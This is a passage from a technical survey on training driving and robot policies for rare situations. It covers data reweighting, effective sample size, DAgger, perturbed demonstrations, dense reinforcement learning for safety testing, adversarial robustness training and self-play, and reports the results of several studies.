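The weights settle when every behaviour has the same excess loss.

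The methods differ in how they choose the targets. Setting every target to zero gives more weight to behaviours with high loss. Re-Mix, an earlier method, trains a policy on the unweighted data and uses that policy's losses as the targets. Parekh and colleagues proposed a meta-gradient method to estimate the lowest loss the policy could reach on each behaviour using the whole dataset.

To find the target for picking up a block on the left, for example, the method takes a training step on all the behaviours with some initial weights. It then measures the loss on left-hand blocks and works out how different weights would have changed it. A behaviour gains weight if the gradient of its loss points in a similar direction to the gradient for left-hand blocks. Demonstrations of blocks in the middle can therefore gain weight too, if learning from them also helps with blocks on the left. The method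 repeats these steps until the weights settle and records the final loss as the target. Once it has a target for every behaviour, it uses the targets to rebalance the data and trains a new policy.

The researchers tested the methods on a mixture of good and poor demonstrations. The table shows how much weight each method put on the poor ones.

| Method | Picking up a block | Drawer or slider |
|---|---|---|
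| Original data | 33% | 33% |
| Targets of zero | 50% | 52% |
| Re-Mix | 53% | 50% |
| Meta-gradient | 6% | 6% |

In the block task, the meta-gradient policy succeeded significantly more often than the zero-target policy at all three positions, and more often than the Re-Mix policy at two of them. In the drawer and slider task, the methods did not differ statistically significantly. In a separate test with only good demonstrations but unequal numbers of each behaviour, the meta-gradient method significantly improved on unweighted training for all five behaviours.

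The meta-gradient method may not find the lowest achievable losses. Its targets in the block task were 1.89 for the poor demonstrations and 1.51 for the good ones. Re-Mix's targets, which came from an ordinarily trained policy, were 0.52 and 0.93. Unless the two methods measured loss on different scales, the first pair can't be the lowest achievable, because an ordinary policy did better. The meta-gradient method may have worked because its target was more lenient for the poor demonstrations than for the good ones, while Re-Mix's was stricter for them.

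The method also requires someone to sort the demonstrations into groups first. It can't help a policy learn the quiet chess move if the players who find it are in the same group as those who don't. A policy that gives the move a probability of 1% already has the lowest achievable loss on that group's records, so there is no excess loss to increase the group's weight.

### Effective sample size

Heavy weights make training depend on a few records. Statisticians measure this by the effective sample size,

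(Σw)²/Σw².

If all the records are independent and equally noisy, a weighted average over them is as uncertain as an ordinary average over the number of records the formula gives. With equal weights, that is the actual number of records.

The table applies it to an archive of 9,990 common records with a weight of 1 and 10 rare ones with a larger weight.

| Weight of each rare record | Rare records' share of the loss | Effective sample size |
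|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 10,000 |
| 10 | 1% | 9,264 |
| 100 | 9% | 1,098 |
| 999 | 50% | 40 |

If 10 of 10,000 records show the rare case, giving each of them a weight of 999 makes the rare and common cases count equally, but it reduces the effective sample size to about 40. If those ten records are near-identical frames from one emergency stop, the effective sample size is about 4.

The formula describes a weighted average, so it can exaggerate how much the weighting harms a large neural network. A network that can treat common and rare situations separately may still learn ordinary driving well from the 9,990 common records. But half of the training signal comes from ten records, so any peculiarity they share will strongly influence the policy. A weight of 10 or 100 leaves a much larger effective sample size. A larger archive also helps. With a million records in the same proportions,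 a weight of 999 leaves an effective sample size of about 4,000.

### Amplified mistakes and neglected routine

Suppose a driver's hand slips once in every 1,000 records on a straight road, jerking the wheel. If the jerk's rarity gives it 999 times the weight of steering straight, the policy with the lowest weighted loss will jerk the wheel half the time. Capping the weights at 15 would reduce this to about 1.5% of the time, which is still far too often for a policy that makes ten decisions a second. Engineers who use rarity weights therefore need to check the records with the largest weights.

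Parekh and colleagues showed that this can happen in practice. In their first test of Re-Mix on mixed demonstrations, the success rate fell for all five behaviours compared with ordinary training, and four of the drops were statistically significant.

Extra weight on one behaviour can also hurt another when both sets of demonstrations are good. With 10 demonstrations of moving the slider and 20 of opening the drawer, a policy trained with Re-Mix succeeded on the slider more often than even a policy trained on equal numbers of each. But it succeeded on the drawer significantly less often than both the balanced policy and the unweighted one. Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how often each task comes up and how serious a failure is, which the training loss doesn't measure.

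### Networks that already fit all their data

Weights matter only if the policy can't fit every record and has to compromise between them. In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2018) tested weighting on networks that could fit all their training data. They trained image classifiers on 5,000 cat images and 5,000 dog images, with weights ranging from 256 to 1 in favour of cats to 256 to 1 in favour of dogs. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images each network classified as dogs. After 1,000 passes through the data, the effect had largely vanished. On average, 82% of the 17 differently weighted models gave a test image the same label, which is about the level of agreement among networks that differed only in their random starting point.

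Log loss explains why. Once a classifier labels an example correctly with a large margin m, the loss on it is close to e^(−m). Multiplying this by a weight w gives

we^(−m) = e^(−(m − ln w)).

A weight of 256 therefore has roughly the same effect as requiring 5.5 extra units of margin. The network can keep lowering its loss by making its outputs larger, so the margins keep growing. The extra 5.5 units matter a great deal when the typical margin is 5, but very little when it is 500. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) develops a formal theory of this effect.

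In Byrd and Lipton's experiments, a penalty on large parameters restored some of the example weights' influence, as this explanation would predict, but dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, did not. Removing examples of one class had a lasting effect, and weights meant to compensate for the missing examples did not reverse it. Discarding common records may therefore work where weighting fails, though the model loses whatever it could have learned from them.

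Another option is to change the loss. *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (2021) studies losses that shrink more slowly as the margin m grows, roughly as 1/m^α. With such a loss, a weight of w is equivalent to multiplying the required margin by w^(1/α), and this effect doesn't fade as the margins grow. If α is 2, a weight of 256 makes the required margin 16 times as large.

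More sophisticated weights may also make little difference to the final model. *Contextures* (2025) shows that, under certain assumptions, even weights that change during training lead to nearly the same final model as no weights. *Neural Networks of Outcome Weighted Learning for Individualized Treatment Rules* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for networks that learn from recorded medical treatments and give more weight to those with better outcomes. Weighting by consequence can therefore lose its effect, as weighting by rarity can.

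But engineers rarely train until the effect disappears. Byrd and Lipton found that a language model usually trained for three or four passes needed more than 100 before its predictions settled under the more extreme weights. Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, trained a small network on handwritten digits, with 100 examples each of two digits and 10 each of two others. Without weights, it learned to distinguish the common digits from each other by step 40, but the rare ones only by step 183. With weights, it learned all the distinctions by about step 70. They also proved that, in a simplified model, ordinary training delays the rare distinctions by a factor of roughly the square root of the imbalance, and that suitable weights remove most of the delay.

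Most of these studies of fading weights concern classification, so it is uncertain how far they apply to imitation learning. A driving policy that makes a few passes over a million frames will probably finish training while the weights still matter. The weights also continue to matter if experts choose different actions in situations the policy can't tell apart, because no network can then fit every record. A large robot policy that trains for hundreds of passes on 60 consistent demonstrations is much closer to Byrd and Lipton's setting. For such a policy, weighting may help halfway through training but no longer help by the end.

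Weighting can't help with a case that is missing from the archive, because there is no record of it to weight. Sudhakar and colleagues note that their own method can't produce a behaviour that never occurs in the driving logs. Even when a case has ten records, giving them more weight adds no information beyond what those ten contain.

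## Producing rare situations through expert queries, simulation and self-play

When an archive has no records of a case, or only ten near-identical ones, the engineer has to produce more. The learner can practise while an expert corrects it, or a simulator can create situations that no driver has recorded. A new situation is useful for training only if it comes with a good action, which is often harder to obtain than the situation itself.

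### Asking the expert about the learner's mistakes

A policy cloned from careful drivers has almost no records of a car on the shoulder of the road. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, proposed collecting such records by letting the learner drive. Their method, DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), repeats three steps:

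1. The learner acts, and ends up wherever its own choices lead.
2. The expert labels each situation the learner reached with the action the expert would have taken there.
3. The engineer adds these labels to all the earlier data and retrains the policy on the whole collection.

This reduces covariate shift, because the policy trains on the situations it will actually face. An untrained policy may crash before it reaches anything worth labelling, however, so the expert can share control in the early rounds. *Inspiration Learning through Preferences* (2018) writes the policy in control during round t as

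βₜπ* + (1 − βₜ)πₜ,

where π* is the expert, πₜ is the learner and βₜ is the expert's share of the decisions. The share shrinks over the rounds until the learner is driving alone.

The "no-regret" in the title describes a learner whose average loss over many rounds approaches that of the best single policy in hindsight. Retraining on all the data is one way to achieve this. According to *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018), any no-regret training method, including some that update the policy on only the newest data, has similar guarantees.

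Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on steering in the racing game Super Tux Kart and on playing Super Mario Bros., and reported that it outperformed earlier methods on both. The expert was a person for the racing game and a planning program for Super Mario Bros. A program can label as many situations as the engineer wants, but labeling takes a person a lot of work. A ten-minute drive at ten decisions a second needs 6,000 labels, and it is hard for people to judge the right steering angle for a car they aren't controlling.

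### Letting a person take over

In a common variant, a person watches the policy drive and takes control when it is about to fail. HG-DAgger adds only the person's actions to the training data. This takes much less labelling, and the person can steer normally instead of choosing a steering angle for each frame. A takeover also shows that the person thought the policy's next action mattered, which none of the rarity weights in the previous section could measure.

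The records still miss failures that the supervisor didn't notice in time, and they include some unnecessary takeovers by nervous supervisors. Takeovers also become rarer as the policy improves. *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2023) puts the disengagement rate of leading self-driving cars at about 2 per 100,000 miles, based on California's reports for 2021. At that rate, recording 100 takeovers requires about 5 million miles of driving.

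### Rare for the expert or rare in the world

Expert queries work well for situations that are rare only because the expert avoids them. Suppose a cloned policy puts a wheel on the shoulder once in every 20 drives and the expert does so once in every 10,000. In 100 practice drives by the policy, the expert could correct it on the shoulder about five times. Collecting five visits to the shoulder from the expert's own driving would take about 50,000 drives.

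Suppose a mattress falls off a lorry ahead in 1 of every 100,000 drives, whoever is at the wheel. A hundred practice drives have a 0.1% chance of including one. Letting the learner drive doesn't raise that chance, because its mistakes don't cause the fall. Even for the learner's own mistakes, an expert's correction is useful only if recovery is possible. The lower bound of Rajaraman and colleagues relies on states from which the learner cannot recover, so it still holds when the learner can query the expert.

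Queries don't automatically help with minority actions either. If the learner asks a hundred typical players what to do in the position with the quiet winning move, about 99 will recommend the recapture. But the engineer can choose whom to ask, and a stronger player with an hour to think may find the winning move.

### Perturbed demonstrations

An engineer can also create recoveries by altering the recordings, without letting the learner drive. The best-known early example is ChauffeurNet, a driving policy that Waymo described in 2018. Waymo reported that 30 million recorded examples were not enough for plain behaviour cloning, so its developers shifted the car's position and heading partway through some recordings and computed a smooth path back to where the driver had gone. They also added penalties for collisions and for leaving the road, so the policy learned from more than copying paths.

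These perturbations are easy to produce and put nobody at risk. But the engineer chooses them, so they may differ from the errors the policy makes, which DAgger finds by running the policy. The computed path back may also be wrong. If the shifted car is beside a parked van, the shortest path back to the lane could go through the van.

A recent successor, SimScale, applies the idea to policies that drive from camera images. It renders what the cameras would have seen from the shifted position and generates a path for the car to follow. In *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving*, Rowe, Girgis and colleagues (2026) compared the planner DrivoR with and without this extra data in HUGSIM, a closed-loop simulator that reconstructs real streets from recordings. The data raised DrivoR's average driving score from 35.7 to 38.1, but the score improved only on medium-difficulty scenes (34.6 to 50.3).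 It fell on easy (73.3 to 64.8), hard (18.8 to 16.8) and extreme scenes (32.5 to 25.8).

On another benchmark, NAVSIM-v2, the score for planning from shifted positions rose from 59.4 to 64.6 with the extra data. This is the skill such data should teach, though SimScale also selected paths that score well on the benchmark's own metric. In HUGSIM's extreme scenes, most of the difficulty comes from other road users, and shifting the car does not prepare a policy for them.

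### The curse of rarity

In principle, a simulator can run until even a one-in-a-million event has occurred often enough, but training on everything it produces may still fail. Liu and Feng (2024) explain why in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, using an argument about variance.

Training adjusts each parameter of a network by an average over n records. Let Yᵢ be the contribution of record i to the adjustment of one parameter. Suppose that a fraction ρ of situations are critical, and that the contributions of all the others cancel out on average. The usual estimate of the adjustment is

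m₁ = (1/n) Σ Yᵢ.

An alternative counts only the critical records but still divides by n:

m₂ = (1/n) Σ YᵢBᵢ,

where Bᵢ is 1 if record i is critical and 0 if it isn't. The terms that m₂ leaves out average zero, so both estimates have the same expected value, μ. Both are therefore unbiased. Their variances, per record, are

σ₁² = E[Y²] − μ²

σ₂² = E[Y²B] − μ².

If contributions are typically as large in critical records as in the others, E[Y²B] equals ρE[Y²], and so

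σ₂² = ρE[Y²] − μ² ≤ ρ(E[Y²] − μ²) = ρσ₁².

The variance of the usual estimate is therefore at least 1/ρ times that of the estimate that uses only critical records. Liu and Feng write ρ as 10^(−r) and call r the rarity. Each time critical events become ten times rarer, this minimum ratio grows tenfold.

For example, suppose one record in 1,000 is critical and always contributes +1, while every other record contributes +1 or −1 with equal probability. The correct adjustment is 0.001. In a batch of 10,000 records, the usual estimate has a standard error of 0.01, ten times the correct adjustment, so it has the wrong sign about 46% of the time. The estimate from critical records has a standard error of 0.0003 and never has the wrong sign. The usual estimate would need about 10 million records to match that precision.

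Discarding the other records removes their noise but doesn't produce any more critical events, so the batch of 10,000 still contains only about ten.

The argument applies less well to behaviour cloning. Early in training, the contributions of ordinary records don't cancel out, because the policy is still learning from them to stay in its lane. Once it has learned that, their contributions average about zero, but each critical record probably contributes more than an ordinary one, since the policy still gets the critical ones wrong. The gap in variance is then smaller than 1/ρ. Liu and Feng say that neither condition has to hold exactly, and that the assumption of equal-sized contributions is most plausible at the start of training.

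They also point out that methods for rebalancing data usually work for ratios of up to about 1,000 to 1, while the ratio for safety-critical driving often exceeds a million to 1. As a policy becomes safer, it also produces fewer critical events to learn from.

Choosing the critical records is difficult. In their 2022 preprint, Liu and Feng warn against using only crashes, because the policy also needs near misses to learn which actions prevented a crash. Even a recording that ends in a crash may contain long stretches before any danger arose.

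### Dense reinforcement learning

Feng and colleagues had already used this idea to test self-driving cars, training simulated background vehicles to cause trouble for the car under test. In ordinary reinforcement learning, these vehicles would spend nearly all their time in moments when nothing they did could lead to a crash.

Their method, dense reinforcement learning, removes those moments. A criticality measure deliberately overestimates the chance that the car will crash within about a second. The method deletes every state where this estimate is negligible and joins the rest, so the result of an episode passes directly from one critical moment to the one before it. The measure reflects danger rather than the gap between action-values, so a car that will be hit whatever it does is in a highly critical state, although none of its choices is decisive.

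In one experiment, a network controlled the eight vehicles nearest to the car, choosing one of 33 actions for each ten times a second. It received a reward of 20 for causing a crash and nothing otherwise. Dense training discarded 80.5% of the episodes completely and 99.3% of all time steps. The network learned to cause crashes from the remaining data, while the same algorithm made no progress when trained on all the data.

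A test full of hostile drivers exaggerates how often a car crashes, so Feng and colleagues correct for it with importance weights. If P is the probability of an episode in natural traffic and q is its probability in the test, a crash in that episode counts as

P/q = product over all steps of P(u | x)/q(u | x),

where u is what the background vehicles do in situation x. The vehicles behave naturally except at a few selected moments, so nearly all the factors are 1. If they deviated at every step, the product could vary enormously from one episode to the next.

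Suppose a dangerous cut-in happens in 1 of every 10,000 natural drives and 1 of every 10 test drives, and the car crashes in a fifth of these cut-ins. In 1,000 test drives, there will be about 100 cut-ins and 20 crashes. Each crash has a weight of 0.001, so the estimated crash rate is 20 × 0.001/1,000, or 1 in 50,000. This matches the natural crash rate, which is one fifth of 1 in 10,000.

The main simulation used 400-metre drives on a two-lane highway.

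| Measure | Natural traffic | Trained background vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes per test | 0.000000158 | 0.00321 |
| Tests needed for the target precision | 190 million | 91,000 |

The trained vehicles caused crashes about 20,000 times as often, but the number of tests needed fell only by a factor of about 2,100 because the crashes were weighted unequally. If every crash had counted equally, about 9,400 tests would have been enough. Unequal weights reduce the effective sample size, so the test needed roughly ten times as many.

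The researchers then tested a real car on two test tracks, surrounding it with virtual vehicles that its software treated as real ones. They reached the target precision after 156 tests on the highway track and 117 on the urban one. They estimated that natural traffic would have required more than 20 million tests on each.

These speed-ups depend on an accurate model of natural traffic. If real drivers cut in twice as often as the model assumes, the estimated rate of the resulting crashes will be half the true rate. The tests varied only the road layout and the behaviour of surrounding vehicles, not weather.

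In these experiments, the traffic learns while the car under test stays the same. Feng and colleagues suggest that the near misses they generated could help train cars, but leave this to future work. Anyone who tries it has to decide whether to keep the weights. Keeping them would return the generated crashes to their tiny natural share of the average loss, though with much less noise than waiting for real ones. Dropping them would give emergencies more influence, but the training data would no longer reflect real traffic.

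### An adversary with a limited budget

In *Sparse Threats, Focused Defense*, Wei, Fan and colleagues (2026) use a method called CARRL to train a driving policy against an adversary that tampers with what the policy observes. The policy receives 26 numbers that describe the car's motion and that of six nearby vehicles. The adversary picks a moment to attack and a target acceleration, then searches for small changes to those numbers that will make the policy choose that acceleration.

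The adversary can attack in at most 5 of the 30 steps in an episode, so it has to choose the steps where an attack does the most harm. It receives a reward only when the car crashes, while the driver is rewarded for speed and penalized for crashing. An adversary rewarded for lowering the driver's total reward might only slow the car down.

The attacks produce few examples, so CARRL stores the attacked moments separately and draws half of every training batch from them. It also penalises the policy for changing its action a lot when an attack changes the observation. Wei and colleagues tested CARRL on unprotected left turns in a traffic simulator.

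| Size of the changes | Collisions, best other method | Collisions, CARRL |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0% | 0% |
| 0.03 | 31.8% | 3.7% |
| 0.05 | 50.5% | 4.4% |
| 0.07 | 61.3% | 38.7% |

CARRL has a large advantage at every attack strength, but it was trained against this kind of adversary and the other methods were not. The attack also assumes that someone can directly alter the car's list of nearby vehicles. Real sensor faults may look different, and a policy that is robust to small changes in that list's values could still fail to recognise a mattress.

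### Self-play between cars

In self-play, the learner interacts with copies of itself, so nobody needs to design an adversary. Rowe and colleagues put a policy in control of every vehicle in a simulated scene. When one copy misjudges a merge, the others have to respond, which creates difficult encounters that human recordings rarely contain. AlphaGo's self-play produced new Go positions in a similar way, but driving, unlike Go, has no rule for determining a winner.

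The researchers split the problem between a teacher and a student. The teacher is a small network that sees the exact position of everything nearby. It learned by reinforcement learning over 25 billion steps of self-play, with rewards such as safety and comfort. These rewards were weighted differently for each car, which produced both cautious and aggressive drivers.

The student is a larger network that sees only images, in a simplified world where vehicles and pedestrians are plain boxes. It learns by DAgger. Copies of the student drive all the cars, and at each state they reach, the researchers start a parallel copy of the simulation, let the teacher drive on, and use the teacher's path as the label. In a trial with a smaller network, this took about 3,000 times fewer steps than reinforcement learning from images to reach the same driving score. The researchers then adapted the student's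 vision to real camera images and left its planning unchanged.

They also compared three ways of training the same planner in their simulator. The table gives the driving scores in HUGSIM after each version was adapted to real images.

| Training method | Easy | Medium | Hard | Extreme | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 45.2 | 22.7 | 10.9 | 4.9 | 18.6 |
| DAgger with one learning car | 61.8 | 32.0 | 15.1 | 24.3 | 30.1 |
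| DAgger in self-play | 65.8 | 38.8 | 13.1 | 24.6 | 33.2 |

Labelling the situations that the learner reached produced 11.5 points of the 14.6-point improvement. Self-play added the other 3.1 points. Some of that gain may come from having more data, because all the cars in a self-play scene supply training examples, rather than only one car.

The gain was smaller over DrivoR cloned from human driving. A self-play version of the same planner, trained without any human paths to copy, averaged 38.5, compared with 35.7 for the cloned version. It did much better on medium scenes (51.9 compared with 34.6) and much worse on extreme ones (21.6 compared with 32.5). If the four difficulty levels counted equally, the two would be almost tied, at 40.0 and 39.8.

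In the extreme scenes, other vehicles try to cause a collision. Rowe and colleagues inspected the drives and found that the cloned planner tended to drive fast and sometimes outran these vehicles, while the self-play planner gave way and often got stuck. Across all the scenes, the cloned planner collided at an average of 5.27 metres a second and the self-play planner at 1.95, with about a seventh of the kinetic energy. The driving score therefore understates how much safer the self-play planner is, though failing to get past an aggressive driver is still poor driving.

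Self-play also can't produce everything that happens on a road. Pedestrians and cyclists in this simulator repeat recorded movements, every scene starts from a recorded one, and plain boxes can't represent debris, unusual obstacles or bad weather.

### Generated scenes

Learned world models could fill some of those gaps. A world model is a network trained on recordings to predict what the cameras will show next, given what they show now and what the car does. Wayve, NVIDIA and Waymo have built such models for driving. An engineer can ask for snow on a street the fleet recorded in summer, or for a mattress in the lane ahead. Some models also let a policy drive through the scene they generate.

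A world model also learns from records, so it has the same shortage of rare events as the policy. If its training videos contain hardly any mattresses, it has little basis for predicting how one slides when a car clips it. The image may look convincing even though the physics is wrong, and such errors are most likely in the scenes the engineer wanted the model for. Liu and Feng similarly point out that inaccurate simulated drivers can make a car look safer or more dangerous than it is.

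Speed is another limitation. Rowe and colleagues measured their box-world renderer at about 1,000 times the speed of HUGSIM, which draws realistic images from reconstructed streets. Realistic rendering is too slow for methods that need billions of steps, so methods that need realistic images have to use far fewer steps.

A world model can generate realistic video without improving the driving of a policy trained on it. To measure whether the generated scenes help, researchers can compare two copies of a policy, one trained with the scenes and one without, in a closed-loop test that doesn't use the same world model. If the same model runs the test, a policy can score well by exploiting the model's errors.

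### Where the right action comes from

Imitation learning can't use a generated situation until something supplies the response to imitate. This is easy in chess, where a program can reach strange positions by playing random moves and Stockfish can search each one for the best reply. Stockfish's answer doesn't depend on how many people would have played the move, so this method works for moves that few people would choose as well as for rare situations.

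A human expert labeling a simulated driving scene can react only to what the simulator draws, so a missing detail can make the label wrong. For example, a driver who would slow down when a ball rolls into the road has no reason to do so if the simulator leaves out the ball.

Training with a reward doesn't require an expert, but someone has to choose the reward's terms. In CARRL, a collision subtracts 1 point, the same amount the driver earns in a single step at top speed. Most of the deterrent must therefore come from the future reward the driver loses by crashing. Changing the penalty would change how the driver behaves, and the method provides no way to tell which penalty is right.

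A teacher with privileged information causes a subtler problem. Suppose a pedestrian is hidden behind a van. The teacher knows the pedestrian's position and brakes, but the student sees only the van. In the student's data, the teacher sometimes brakes and sometimes doesn't for identical images of a van, and the student can't tell why. It can only learn an average of the two, as it would from experts who disagree. Rowe and colleagues acknowledge this limitation.

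An action that is correct in simulation can be wrong on a real road. If simulated drivers always brake when another car pushes in, the best policy in simulation is to push in. Self-play can develop this problem because copies of one policy may come to rely on each other's habits. Varying the drivers' rewards reduces this risk. Rowe and colleagues expect the best real-world policies to combine self-play with human data.

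### Too many emergencies

A policy can also learn the wrong response from realistic emergencies if it sees too many of them. Suppose that when a car in the next lane drifts towards the line, it cuts in 1% of the time. The penalty is 1 for braking needlessly and 50 for failing to brake for a real cut-in. Not braking has an expected penalty of 0.5, so the better choice is to carry on and keep watching.

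Suppose an engineer adds generated scenes until cut-ins are 100 times as common in training. About half of the drifting cars now cut in, the expected penalty for not braking rises to 25, and a policy trained by reward learns to brake every time. On a real road, 99 of every 100 of those stops are unnecessary, and some will surprise the driver behind. Weighting each cut-in by one hundredth would restore the correct balance. As with imbalanced demonstrations, the mixture would matter much less if the policy could tell which drifting cars were going to cut in.

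CARRL shows some signs of overcaution. With no attacks, it averaged 10.98 metres a second through the left turn, compared with 12.97 for PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method. Neither policy collided in that test, so driving more slowly brought no measured benefit there.

More emergencies in training can instead make a policy less cautious. When Wei and colleagues let the adversary attack at every step of training, the resulting policy drove too aggressively and did worse than CARRL both in clean traffic and under occasional attacks. They attribute this to a lack of ordinary driving in its training data. Under constant attack, CARRL had fewer collisions than this policy but completed slightly fewer turns, so more of its attempts must have ended with the car neither crashing nor completing the turn.

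Measuring only the collision rate would miss that last kind of failure, because a car can't crash in a junction it never enters. Tests of a policy trained on emergencies therefore need to include ordinary traffic and count unfinished trips and needless braking.
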